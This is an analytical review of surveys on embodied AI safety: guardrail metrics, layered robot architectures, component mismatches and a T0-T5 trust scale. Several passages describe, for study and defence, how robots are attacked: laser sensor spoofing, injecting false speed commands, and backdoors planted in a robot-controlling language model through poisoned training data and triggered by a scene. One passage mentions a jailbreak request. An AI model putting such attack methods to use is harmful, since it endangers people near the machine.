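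The fourth measure, the residual violation score, is less useful because it averages how far the final actions exceed their limits over all movements and all constraints. With 1,000 movements and ten constraints, one severe violation is divided by 10,000. The definitions also seem to contain a mistake, since they count modifying, blocking and escalating to a person as interventions, but not switching to a fallback. Under a literal reading, a guardrail that always handed control to a safe backup would score zero for interventions.

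The review's main claim is that none of the eleven lines of research it covers supplies a complete check between a model and its actuators. Research on VLAs mostly reports task success. Barrier functions assume a valid state estimate. Runtime assurance, the tradition behind Simplex, assumes a monitor that can evaluate the controller. Language guardrails do not check geometry or timing.

This is probably true, but it is a weaker finding than it sounds, because once a reviewer has sorted the literature by speciality, each speciality will lack what the others provide. The review reports no experiment on whether any combined system does the whole job, which would be more telling. It also leaves out broader robotics standards and certification, so it provides little evidence about the certified safety controllers already in use on industrial robots. The sole author, Or, is the chief executive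 of a company called STATE16, and nobody else's judgement went into the choice of sources. To its credit, the review states that the case for a separate layer would weaken if tests showed that low-level filters, language guardrails or a model's own confidence consistently prevented silent failures across many kinds of machine.

### How one fault travels through the machine

The stale map in the warehouse was a fault in one place that caused harm in another. Feng and colleagues build their survey around such cases. They divide a robot into four layers:

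1. The physical interaction layer contains the sensors, actuators and power supply.
2. The system and middleware layer contains the operating system and the software that passes messages between the robot's programs.
3. The algorithm and decision layer contains perception, planning and control, including any language model or VLA.
4. The cloud-edge and data layer contains training data, software updates and links to a fleet of other robots.

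They follow three attacks through these layers. In the first, an attacker fires a laser at the distance sensor. The perception software reports an object that isn't there, and the vehicle brakes hard. In the second, an attacker joins the robot's internal message network, which requires no credentials, and sends a false speed command. The motors exceed their safe range without the planner's involvement. In the third, an attacker plants a backdoor by adding a poisoned recording to the training data, and a particular scene triggers it, perhaps months later and in another country.

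Accidents can take the same routes as attacks. Fog or a badly calibrated camera can put a false object into the perception output as effectively as a laser can. A drifting clock or a lost message can leave the controller acting on old information, and an incompatible software update can change the robot's behaviour. Safety engineers have reason to work with security teams, because a check placed where a route crosses between layers may stop both accidents and attacks.

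In one experiment in the survey, researchers planted backdoors in a language model that controlled a robot. Backdoors that produced correctly formatted commands survived translation into robot instructions and caused movements, while those written as ordinary sentences often did not. The fixed command format therefore filtered out some attacks by accident, but it offered no protection against an attacker who knew it.

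Feng and colleagues also propose five grades of physical consequence, from S1, an anomaly in data with no physical effect, to S5, severe injury or death. S4 includes an imminent risk of harm that requires somebody to step in. A robot holding out a mug of boiling water to a toddler would be an S4 event even if an adult took the mug away in time. The distance filter recorded nothing wrong in the same scene because it checks where the robot is, not what could happen to the child.

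The paper claims that no existing survey rigorously addresses all four layers. This claim needs some caution, because the paper's own comparison table credits a 2025 Chinese-language survey by Xu and co-workers with systematic coverage of all four.

### Do mismatches between components cause the harm?

In the second of these attacks the planner and the motors both did their jobs. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, take this idea further. They argue that a significant class of failures comes neither from weaknesses in language models nor from classic faults in machinery, but from mismatches that appear when the two are joined. They give four reasons:

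- An action can match what the person meant and still be physically unsafe, because language leaves out force, friction and timing.
- The same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another.
- Small errors grow as they pass from perception to decision to action and back again.
- Steps or components that are each safe can add up to an unsafe whole.

The distance filter can illustrate the last of these. Suppose a toddler is 1.5 metres from the robot when the camera takes a picture. The detector finds her correctly, but the result takes 0.4 seconds to reach the filter, and by then she has run 0.8 metres towards the robot and is 0.7 metres away. The filter still uses the 1.5-metre distance, so it permits a speed of 1.0 metre per second instead of 0.2. The detector, formula and wheels all worked correctly, and the harm came from an assumption about timing that neither team wrote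 down.

This kind of failure is real, and testing each component separately would miss it. But Ma and colleagues go too far when they write that the dependence on physical state makes checking before execution and "policy certification fundamentally insufficient". This is a good objection to a list of approved actions, or to certifying a model by itself, but a poor one to barrier functions and reachability checks, which recalculate the limit from the current state many times a second. It also doesn't undermine a safety case, which covers a whole machine in a stated environment and can include a limit on how old a distance reading may be.

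Safety engineers would also find the argument familiar. STPA, a hazard-analysis method that Feng and colleagues list among the established methods of functional safety, already treats accidents as the result of interactions between components, including components that work as specified. The newer difficulty is that one component is now a language model, and nobody has specified what it guarantees to the others. While a camera supplier can state a maximum delay, a language model's supplier cannot state how the robot will interpret "clear the table".

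The reviews appear to agree about mismatches, but this is partly because two of them share an author. Yue Zhang of Shandong University co-wrote both *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* and *From bits to atoms*, which name nearly the same four gaps. Yang and colleagues name three of them in similar words. Li and colleagues at Fudan cite the argument in their own survey, but object that it does not classify attacks and defences for each component. That is a little harsh, since Ma and colleagues do classify attacks by which assumption of the system each one breaks. But a robot maker also needs the list of defences, because knowing that the parts don't fit together is of limited use without knowing which part to change.

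### Placing a household robot on a scale of trust

Yang and colleagues organise their survey into four layers, divided by responsibility rather than by software component. The model layer proposes actions, and the system layer carries them out with hardware limits and fallbacks. The evidence layer shows which claims about the robot the company can justify, and the deployment layer keeps those claims true once the robot is in use. The layers therefore don't match those in *From bits to atoms*, where everything up to the cloud is part of the machine.

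Their aim is "sustained safe success", meaning that the robot keeps completing its tasks while the risk stays acceptable. They measure it with the safe-success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation. If a robot completes 80 of 100 tasks but commits an unacceptable violation in 12 of those 80, its ordinary success rate is 80% and its safe-success rate is 68%. The handover of boiling water would be one of the 12, because the child asked for water and received it, so the task counts as completed. A robot that refused every request would score zero, so a company cannot raise the rate by making its robot refuse more often.

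They then propose six levels, T0 to T5. Each level applies to a claim about one robot doing one job in one setting. The company has to support the claim in five areas: capability, safety, engineering of the whole system, evidence, and management in use. The claim's level can be no higher than the level reached in the weakest area that matters for safety.

| Level | What the company has to justify |
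|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing yet, however good the demonstrations look |
| T1 | Narrow, largely predefined behaviour, with independent physical limits and constant supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and a person ready to take over |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, including noticing when to stop or ask for help |
| T4 | Several tasks in a validated setting, and foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
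| T5 | A process that keeps the claim valid as models, tasks and sites change |

The paper's example of T3 is a warehouse robot that picks and places specified kinds of object in workspaces where the company has validated it. The household robot is harder to classify. Even if the company has tested it thoroughly in mock kitchens and fitted a distance filter, a guard for hot objects and a second sensor, the claim "clears tables unsupervised in homes with small children" is still at T0, because none of the evidence comes from such homes. A narrower claim about the same robot, "moves plates along a fixed route in a closed test kitchen, with independent limits on speed and force and a supervisor at the stop button", could reach T1.

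To reach T3 in a real home, the robot would have to recognise when it was outside the conditions it was validated for. If the company's tests covered only dishes, a half-finished jigsaw on the table would be outside those conditions. A person might not consider the jigsaw unusual, and it is hard to see which sensor reading would identify it as a condition the tests didn't cover.

The scale's main weakness is that it has no thresholds. Two companies could both claim T3 for a kitchen robot, one after 300 trials and the other after three million. Yang and colleagues say that standards for each field would have to set the thresholds, and that the scale is not a certification scheme. It would still help a buyer who has only seen a video of a robot loading a dishwasher. The buyer could ask which level the company claims, for which homes, and what happens to the claim after the next software update.

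### Alignment as one input among several

These reviews make an argument about the whole system and treat alignment as one part of it, without really joining certification and alignment. In Or's guardrail, alignment is part of semantic validity, one of seven checks. Feng and colleagues list alignment as one of four attributes of a safe robot, along with controllability, interpretability and recoverability, and leave general alignment theory out of their scope. Yang and colleagues divide alignment between the model layer, which includes preferences about safety, and the deployment layer, which determines who may give the robot instructions.

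This approach has some merit. If every check has to pass, a failed check on intent stops the robot however good its brakes are. Engineers can also ask for evidence about intent, just as they do for stopping distances. The approach works fairly well against a jailbreak. The teenager's request to throw knives should fail the semantic check, and if it doesn't, the arm's speed is still limited.

Treating alignment as a separate category works less well where people's wishes shape the other checks. Somebody chose half a metre as the safe distance. Somebody also has to decide whether a 10% false block rate is acceptable, and the answer may differ between a toddler's parents and a grandmother who lives alone and can't get her tea when the robot is wrongly blocked. The reviews mostly treat these choices as engineering settings, but they also determine how much convenience some people give up for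 the safety of others, which is easy to overlook when alignment has its own category.

The measurements have a similar problem. Feng and colleagues propose to assess alignment by how often the robot completes tasks under a reward model centred on people. If that model rewards an empty table, a robot that packs away the jigsaw has completed its task and scores as aligned. They also use "action-feasibility alignment" to mean checking plans against physical limits, as a safety filter does. A robot could pass this check while doing something nobody wanted.

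Yang and colleagues come closest to a real connection because they use assurance cases, the same kind of structured argument as safety cases. The top claim must name the robot, its tasks, its surroundings, the acceptable risk and the authority structure. For the dispute over the pills, the company would have to write one claim for a home where the grandmother controls her own medicines and another for a home where her son does. Much of the evidence about the arm and the brakes could support both claims. A regulator could then see whose instructions the robot follows, but the framework has no method for deciding whose it should follow.
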